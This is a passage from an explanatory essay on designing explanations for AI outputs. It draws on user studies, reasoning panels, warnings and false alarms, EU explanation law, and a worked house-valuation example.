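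The automatic explanations were not really fixed either, because they moved from definitions to the rules behind a conclusion and then to the overall strategy as the trainees gained experience over the three days. The experiment therefore compared layers that people opened themselves with layers that the system opened on a schedule. The schedule may work better for teaching a skill, because trainees don't know which explanations they need and many won't make the effort to look. An owner with one price to check has less to learn and a clearer idea of what to ask.

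### Control and order

People might benefit from controlling an explanation as well as from opening it. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested this with 64 non-experts in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*. Participants studied a program that sorts cases into two categories, and saw examples of what would have to change for a case to switch categories. One group got examples generated with fixed settings, another got examples generated with random settings, and a third chose which features to weight more heavily and which to leave out. Everyone could generate new examples as often as they liked.

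The three groups understood the program about equally well and were equally satisfied. People with fixed settings felt they understood it best, while those with control reported the most mental effort and frustration. Kölmel and colleagues had deliberately given all the groups equivalent information, and they point out that interactive explanations did better in many earlier studies partly because they gave more information. An explanation that opens in steps can have the same advantage over a shorter fixed one. A "Why?" link is much simpler than a set of weights, so it may not take the same extra effort, but a valuation site that lets owners adjust how it calculates its reasons could well tire them.

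More detailed and more personalized explanations have also had mixed results in studies of recommender systems, which suggest things like films or events. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026) describes two of these studies. Gedikli and colleagues found that tag clouds, which show an item's features as a cluster of words, made recommendations seem more transparent and satisfying but took more effort to read. Tintarev and Masthoff found that matching the features in an explanation to the user's tastes increased satisfaction but made decisions worse.

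Munduku and Negre then changed only the order of the information. Their 122 participants first wrote about four situations, each describing an offer such as an activity or event. Software recorded which kinds of information each person mentioned (such as price, travel or availability), how prominent each kind was, and which kinds they mentioned together. It then ordered the six sentences of a new explanation for each person, putting the most prominent kind of information first and placing the two kinds the person most often mentioned together side by side. For someone who had often linked price with travel, the travel sentence could move from last place to second.

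| Order of the same six sentences | Correct answers to comprehension questions |
|---|---|
| Based on the reader's own writing | 86.5% |
| Chosen by a language model from the reader's profile | 73.0% |
| Based on another person's writing | 66.0% |
| Based on the average of the other participants | 63.9% |

People understood the explanation better when its order suited them, but the order had no reliable effect on whether they accepted the recommendation. That may be a good sign, because it suggests an explanation can become clearer without becoming more persuasive. However, the explanations were only six sentences long, and every sentence was visible. In a layered explanation, the order also determines which sentences most people never see. A valuation site would also seldom have four pieces of a visitor's writing to learn from.

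### Reasoning panels in chat assistants

Some chat assistants write out their reasoning before they answer and put it in a panel that the user can open, which may be the most familiar layered explanation today. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, a 2025 paper, compared raw reasoning from the model DeepSeek R1 with summaries of it, explanations of it written afterwards, and reasoning that was verifiably correct. Participants rated the raw reasoning as the most mentally demanding, effortful and frustrating to read.

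The findings on effort support showing a summary first, with the full text underneath. But a summary can leave out signs that the answer is wrong. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people told right answers from wrong ones slightly better with the full reasoning text than with a summary, though the groups were too small for that difference to be reliable.

People also react to the reasoning in opposite ways. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes Hippo, an interface that turns a model's reasoning into a tree of steps the user can inspect and edit. Of the 16 participants whose reactions it reports, 7 felt more cautious about the final answer, 7 felt less cautious and 2 noticed no change. Some saw no need to read the steps, and one said reading them every time might not be practical. Most said they would check the reasoning when asking for advice for themselves, which fits the rule that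 asking for detail is worthwhile when a mistake would be serious.

Making the reasoning easier to follow doesn't necessarily make errors easier to see. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites a study in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but also made incorrect ones more persuasive. It also cites a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which people thought more highly of the help they received but performed no better.

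*Watching AI Think* (2026) reports that conversational explanations improved people's understanding compared with conventional ones, but also increased overreliance. It also cites a comparison of no explanation, step-by-step reasoning, and references after the answer, in which people were most satisfied with the references. For the owner of the 420,000 house, a reference might be a link to the sales the tool used, which is easier to check than several paragraphs of reasoning.

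These findings show that the form of the reasoning affects effort and trust. But none of the studies compared a panel that starts closed with the same panel left open, so they don't show whether people judge answers better when they have to click to see the reasoning.

### A layered answer to "why 420,000?"

Suppose that, in the valuation example, the tool has recorded the owner's house as 95 square metres and the one down the road as 115, when both are 115. The tool also has no record that the owner has just replaced the boiler. The table combines the findings above in a sketch of an answer with four layers, each opening from the one before. The sales and error figures are invented.

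| Layer | What the owner reads | Motive it serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One-line reason | We priced this as a 95 m² house with an old boiler on a main road. Is that right? | Error checking, with a little for curiosity |
| 2. Answer to the foil | You expected 500,000, like the house down the road. We value that house at 500,000 because it has 20 m² more (55,000), a newer boiler (20,000) and a better garden (5,000). | Curiosity about the gap, and error checking |
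| 3. Evidence and uncertainty | Six similar houses nearby sold for 390,000 to 450,000 this year. Nine in ten of our estimates here are within 60,000 of the sale price. | Error checking |
| 4. Data and method | The floor area comes from the public register and the boiler's age from a 2015 certificate. We have no data on interiors. | Curiosity about the tool, and tracing an error |

#### The one-line reason

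If the tool followed Springer and Whittaker's advice and began with the strongest contributors, the first line would mention the main road but not the floor area, so the first layer would leave out the most expensive mistake.

The example instead begins with facts that the owner can check. This follows an untested proposal by Spillner and colleagues to mention first what the user is least likely to know. There is better evidence for keeping this layer short. People found summaries easier to read than raw reasoning, and a brief account was enough to restore disappointed learners' trust. But an owner with a wrong floor area needs help finding the error, not more trust, and no experiment has tested whether a line like this helps people catch mistakes.

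The placement matters because people stop opening layers. Of the 100 owners at the start of this section, 4 got a wrong price, disagreed with it and clicked the link. If an error such as a wrong floor area is visible in the first layer and they notice it half the time, they catch an average of 2. If it is visible only in the fourth layer and half of the readers stop at each step, only one in eight of those who open the first layer reaches the fourth. With the same chance of noticing the error, they catch an average of 0.25.

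#### The answer to the foil

The second layer depends on what the owner expected, so the tool prompts them for that. Buçinca and colleagues' contrastive explanations improved people's skill at a task, which supports explaining how the recommendation differs from what the owner expected. But Riveiro and Thill found that contrastive explanations didn't seem appropriate when a system's output clashed with expectations, perhaps because the system was often wrong.

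The figures in this layer therefore need to refer to something the owner can check, such as "20 m² more", since the owner can measure the house. An experiment would still have to test whether people enter a price, and whether they then notice the error or accept the neat sum of 80,000.

#### The evidence and its uncertainty

Nearby sales let an owner judge the price without relying on the tool's reasons, and a typical error shows how much to trust the price. Here the error gives a range of 360,000 to 480,000. The owner's 500,000 is outside that range, which should prompt the owner to look for a wrong fact instead of attributing the gap to ordinary error. The wording needs care, because *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* also cites work showing that how a system expresses certainty changes how much people rely on it.

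Putting the evidence third may be a mistake. Warren and colleagues' participants were less likely to open all of the source documents when they had seen the AI's reasons. Owners who reach the third layer have already read two layers of reasons and may feel they have seen enough. A designer could put a link to the sales beside the first line, so that owners can reach the evidence without going through the reasons. No one has compared the two orders, and the layered order in the table is only a guess.

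#### The data and method

The last layer is for owners who want to understand the tool or find out where "95" came from. Mao's results support making it easy to reach, since links to deep explanations were associated with better decisions, and many of the requests seemed to come from a wish to learn. Kizilcec's disappointed learners trusted the grading less after seeing the data behind it. But if a valuation site left this layer out to avoid that loss of trust, the owner couldn't find out where the wrong floor area came from.

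#### Correcting the input

Every layer that shows a fact should also let the owner correct it. Entering 115 square metres raises the price by 55,000 to 475,000, and entering the new boiler raises it by another 20,000 to 495,000. The remaining 5,000 is the difference between the gardens, and the owner can see that the original price wasn't absurd given the data the tool had.

Correcting an input also lets the owner test the explanation. If the tool attributes 55,000 to the floor area but the price rises by only 8,000 after the owner corrects it, either the reasons are unfaithful or the features interact in a way the list doesn't show. Seventeen of Springer's 41 participants tried something similar, changing their writing to influence the E-meter, although this made no clear difference to how accurate they thought it was. Kölmel and colleagues' finding about effort is a reason to ask for facts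 about the house rather than settings. No experiment here has tested whether a correction box helps owners find errors in a valuation.

Muralidhar warns that users who learn too much about a system can game it. A seller who knows that each square metre adds 2,750 could enter 130 in the box even if the house is smaller. The site could label the figure as supplied by the owner until someone measures the house, so that a buyer who opens the fourth layer would know where it came from.

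## When should a system explain without being asked?

All four layers in that sketch appear only after a click, so they don't reach owners who think 420,000 is a normal price or first-time sellers who have no idea what their house is worth. If the tool has recorded the wrong floor area, either group could sell for too little without seeing the "95 m²" that would have warned them.

A designer can try to reach people who don't ask for an explanation by asking for their own answer first, by giving reasons unasked when the tool is unsure or the stakes are high, by watching for signs of puzzlement, or by asking them what looks unfamiliar. All of these methods also interrupt people who have nothing to check.

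### Asking for the user's answer first

If owners enter their own estimate of their house's value before the site shows one, an owner who enters 500,000 and then sees 420,000 will easily notice the gap. The same owner might have accepted 420,000 if the site had shown it first.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether designs like this help people reject wrong advice. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right for three-quarters of the meals. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so it suggested replacing an ingredient that contained less. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful reader could have noticed that one was missing.

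Two of the designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these added the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure. Three others withheld them at first. Participants either answered alone and could then revise, waited 30 seconds, or saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button. Buçinca and colleagues call these three designs cognitive forcing functions, a medical term for devices such as checklists that interrupt a quick judgement. The table shows how well people found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong.

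| Design | Found the right ingredient | Followed the AI's mistake | Made another mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | (no advice) | 51% |
| Suggestion and reasons shown at once | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Suggestion and reasons held back | 27% | 48% | 26% |

When the AI was wrong, holding the advice back more than tripled the share of right answers, but people working alone still did much better. Over all the meals, the two groups with advice found the right ingredient about equally often (56 and 57 per cent), which implies that holding the advice back lowered the share of right answers by roughly five percentage points on the meals where the AI was right.

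The experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than asking on demand. The three designs that held advice back did not differ significantly from one another, but only about 44 people used each one, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. The button hid both the AI's suggestion and its reasons, whereas a "Why this price?" link hides only the reasons, so the owner already has 420,000 in mind by the time they can click it.

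People found designs more complex when they held advice back, and the more they trusted the AI and liked a design, the worse they did when the advice was wrong. A company that chose its design by customer ratings would therefore tend to pick one that is worse for catching errors. Holding advice back may also help some people more than others. When the advice was wrong, the share of answers with both the ingredient and the replacement right rose from 2 to 11 per cent among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3 to 6 per cent among the rest, a rise that could be chance. However, both groups improved by about the same amount at finding the ingredient.

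Later results are less encouraging. In the 2024 experiment on choosing exercises, people who committed to an answer first learned no more than people who read a contrast with a predicted choice. Participants in Spillner and colleagues' study always answered first, but they still gave up many correct answers that the AI challenged. So seeing a disagreement doesn't ensure that people check carefully.

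Asking people to decide first helps even less when they can't judge the output. Suppose a first-time seller judges correctly whether a house is worth more than 450,000 only 60 per cent of the time, while the tool is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 42 houses in 100. The seller will be wrong about 36 of those and the tool about only 6 (14 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for the better-informed owner in the earlier example). The seller will also agree with 4 of the tool's 10 mistakes.

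### When the tool is unsure or the stakes are high

The site could instead open the panel automatically when its estimate is unreliable. In a district with few sales, for example, nine in ten estimates might be within 150,000 of the sale price rather than within 60,000.

Some support for this comes from a study of autonomous driving summarised in Riveiro's slides, probably a 2013 one that displayed the car's uncertainty to the driver. Drivers took over faster and their trust matched the car's abilities better. They also looked away from the road more, which may be fine if the display reliably shows them when to look back. In the meal experiment, however, showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure made no significant difference compared with showing reasons alone. A percentage may make people more careful without showing them what to check.

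A bigger problem is that a tool normally calculates its uncertainty as if its data were correct. If it wrongly has 95 square metres on record, it will give the usual range for a house of that size, and nothing will trigger the panel. The simulated AI's mistakes were similar, because a system that has overlooked an ingredient can still have high confidence in the ones it found. A designer could catch some of these errors by comparing sources. If the public register gives 95 square metres and an old advertisement gives 115, that conflict is a better reason to interrupt the owner than a wide range would be.

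Stakes are easier to reason about. At the earlier error rates, and by the rule for when asking is worthwhile, reading the reasons for a normal-looking price makes sense only if the loss from a mistake would be more than 74 times the effort of reading. If reading takes two minutes, the loss has to be equivalent to about two and a half hours. Selling a house for 55,000 too little easily passes that test. A bad film wastes about two hours, so it would fail even if film suggestions were wrong as often as the prices.

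But the site has no information about what a visitor will do with the price, so a nosy neighbour sees the same page as someone about to sell. The site could wait to show the recorded facts until the visitor takes an action with higher stakes, such as clicking "List my house at this price". This design still needs testing, including its timing, because someone who has already decided to sell may not want to reconsider.

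### Reading the need from behaviour

Some owners notice that 420,000 is odd and close the page without asking. A system could try to detect their puzzlement and offer an explanation. Riveiro outlines a system that would model the user from eye movements, facial expressions, physiological signals and speech, and adapt its explanations accordingly. This is a research plan, with no results on whether such a system would show explanations at the right times.

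Some signals could help a system decide when to explain. Brandebusemeyer's passengers reacted physically when the car braked, and Di Prisco and Dello Russo's participants took much longer over a puzzle after an odd suggestion. But people who had just failed a puzzle slowed down about as much even when the AI suggested nothing. A system that only timed them couldn't have distinguished confusion about the AI from self-doubt, and a long pause on a valuation site may just mean that the user was interrupted.

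Deliberate actions are probably a better guide than pauses. An owner who runs the valuation twice with the same details, or goes back to check the postcode, has come close to asking a question. The system can also detect these actions without a camera. Some of the Facebook users wanted explanations because they worried about their personal data, and watching their faces to decide when to explain would hardly reassure them. Watching faces could also bring legal duties. According to Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, organisations in the EU have had to inform people since August 2026 when they use emotion recognition on them, and software that detects confusion from a face might count.

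However good detection becomes, it can identify only people who have noticed something odd. An owner who thinks 420,000 is normal won't frown, pause or go back.

### Asking what looks unfamiliar

A prompt can ask people whether anything looks unfamiliar. In the Facebook interviews, unfamiliar content was the main thing people wanted explained, which suggests that "unfamiliar" is a sensible word to use. Haque and colleagues' participants also wanted some control over recommendations and explanations, partly because they thought it would help Facebook correct its mistakes. A prompt to ordinary users needs plain words. In trial interviews, people didn't recognise the term "explainability", so the researchers asked about "reasoning" and "hints" instead.

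A similar prompt in medicine requires clinicians to explicitly rule out an alternative before they settle on a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies suggesting that interventions at the moment of decision improve diagnostic accuracy more than training clinicians about bias beforehand.

A prompt asking a homeowner to check a valuation needs to include facts they can recognise, for instance "95 m², old boiler, main road: is any of this wrong?" A first-time seller who can't judge the price can still judge these facts, so this prompt probably has the best chance of reaching people who can't evaluate the output. If the system showed only a price of 420,000 and asked "Does anything look unfamiliar?", anyone who wasn't already surprised would probably say no.

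The question can also cause problems. It suggests that something is wrong, so some people will find a fault to please the site. Others will confirm the facts and think they have checked the price, although the tool may have weighed correct facts badly. These are guesses, because the Facebook interviews didn't test a prompt.

### Warnings that people learn to ignore

Any automatic prompt will sometimes appear when the output is correct, and the share of these false alarms grows as the tool improves. For example, if a site warns owners about 70 per cent of wrong prices and 20 per cent of right ones, most of its warnings will be false once fewer than 22 per cent of its prices are wrong.

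| For 1,000 owners | Tool right 90% of the time | Tool right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about wrong prices | 70 | 7 |
| Warnings about right prices | 180 | 198 |
| Share of false alarms | 72% | 97% |

With the better tool, 97 per cent of warnings will be false alarms, so an owner will usually be right to ignore one. To bring that share back down to 72 per cent without missing any more errors, the site could warn about only 18 of the 990 right prices, or 1.8 per cent, which is about one-eleventh of the current rate.

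People may learn to ignore warnings quickly. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people form a general rule about when to follow the AI instead of judging each explanation on its merits, and people could form a similar rule about warnings. Springer's participants spent less time on each explanation as they saw more of them. In the meal experiment, each person used a design for only 13 meals, including one for practice, so the design's benefits might fade over months of daily use.

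Riveiro lists other drawbacks of unnecessary explanations, including more mental effort, too much information and lost time. Revealing a system's limits can also make people rely on it too little. A loan officer who sees 40 warnings a day is much more likely to tire of them than an owner who checks a price on one site once in ten years. The officer will probably keep paying attention to a specific question such as "Is the applicant's income really 1,200 a month?" for longer than to "This prediction may be unreliable", because the specific question takes only a second to dismiss when it is a false alarm.

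### What European law requires

EU law requires some explanations whether or not the user is surprised. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has special rules for decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A free valuation probably isn't such a decision, but a bank's automatic refusal of a mortgage because of that valuation probably would be.

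The GDPR requires organisations that make certain automated decisions to tell people, without being asked, that they do so, how the logic works and what the consequences may be. People can also request this information, and the GDPR uses the same phrase in both cases, "meaningful information about the logic involved". The timing differs, however. An organisation that collects data directly from someone must give the unrequested information at that point, before there is any decision to explain. This is a feedforward explanation, while someone who asks after a refusal wants a feedback explanation.

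In the leading case on such requests, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked why she had failed, she was told little more than that the agency had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

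In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in her position have "a genuine right to an explanation". The agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

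The words "actually applied" come close to legally requiring faithful explanations. A plausible account that doesn't match what the agency did would not be enough, and the judges held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the real assessment and the result it had given CK. This could be a problem for companies that reconstruct reasons with methods such as LIME, which approximate the original model with simpler ones that sometimes match it only loosely.

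A company that claims trade secrecy must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person can see, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Kowalski reported in August 2026 that a proposal to amend the GDPR was before the European Parliament, so the law may change.

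The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a person makes the final decision but relies on an AI system. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, someone affected by the decision can have the organisation that used the system explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and access to credit, and applies only where no other EU law already provides it. The person must consider the decision harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but they can use the right even if they expected a refusal.

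It isn't entirely clear when this right takes effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the law on high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, delays three sections of the Act until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Article 86 isn't in those sections, so under the timetable's wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. As of December 2026, an organisation could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, while a person refused a job could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list of uses.

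The postponement also covers most duties of organisations that use high-risk systems, including the duty to tell people about that use. So for 16 months, people may have a right to ask about a system even though the Act does not require anyone to tell them it is being used.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommender systems use, why these criteria matter, and any options for changing them. Users don't have to ask for this explanation, but it is general. A Facebook user who wonders why one strange post appeared has to work it out from the criteria.

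| Law | What people get unasked | What people can request |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, fully automated decisions | Notice of such decisions, their general logic and their consequences | Their data and how the software used them in the decision |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | Notice that the organisation uses such a system, from December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | The main criteria behind recommendations | Nothing about a single recommendation |

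### Reasons for people who aren't surprised

Surprise is a sensible trigger if explanations are meant to help people use a system well, but a poor one if people are entitled to reasons. Someone who has had five credit applications refused expects the sixth refusal, so a system that explains only surprising decisions will explain the least to people it repeatedly and unfairly turns down. The judges in CK's case reasoned, without mentioning surprise, that people can't properly use their right to contest an automated decision if they don't know the reasons for it.

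*Normative vs Pragmatic* (Eiband, Schneider and Buschek, 2018) describes a normative and a pragmatic view of explanation. On the normative view, the reasons for explaining are legal and ethical, so a full account should be available, perhaps on a help page or through a telephone hotline. Many people may never look at it, because knowing that they could is enough. On the pragmatic view, explanations should make the system easier to use, so they should be short, concern the recommendation on the screen and appear gradually during the task. Eiband and colleagues expect very few people to open an explanation that is separate from the interface. They suggest treating the normative view as a minimum standard and adding pragmatic explanations to it.

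CK's case has since moved the legal minimum towards the pragmatic view. The judges wanted a concise explanation that dealt with this customer's data, whereas a complete technical account on a help page would meet the normative standard as Eiband and colleagues describe it.

One reply to the argument from entitlement is that people can have a right to reasons without having to read them, so a clear notice with detail on request respects those who don't want any. The GDPR and the AI Act already largely work this way, and people who expected the decision have the same right to ask. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, instead calls for official guidelines that encourage organisations to explain every automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects without waiting for a request. It argues that people who don't understand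 a decision can't detect mistakes or discrimination in it.

Explanation on request works only if asking is easy. A link can show an explanation at once, while an organisation usually has a month to answer a formal request under the GDPR. CK asked a credit agency to explain its assessment after she was refused a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency hadn't explained enough, and she was still trying to enforce that ruling when the Court of Justice gave its judgment in February 2025.

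For a recommended film or a strange post, a visible link to an explanation is probably enough. A refusal of credit, a job or housing should come with its main reason and the facts behind it in a line or two, with the rest available on request. The organisation has to add only one layer of text, and people who have come to expect refusals don't have to ask why they were refused again.
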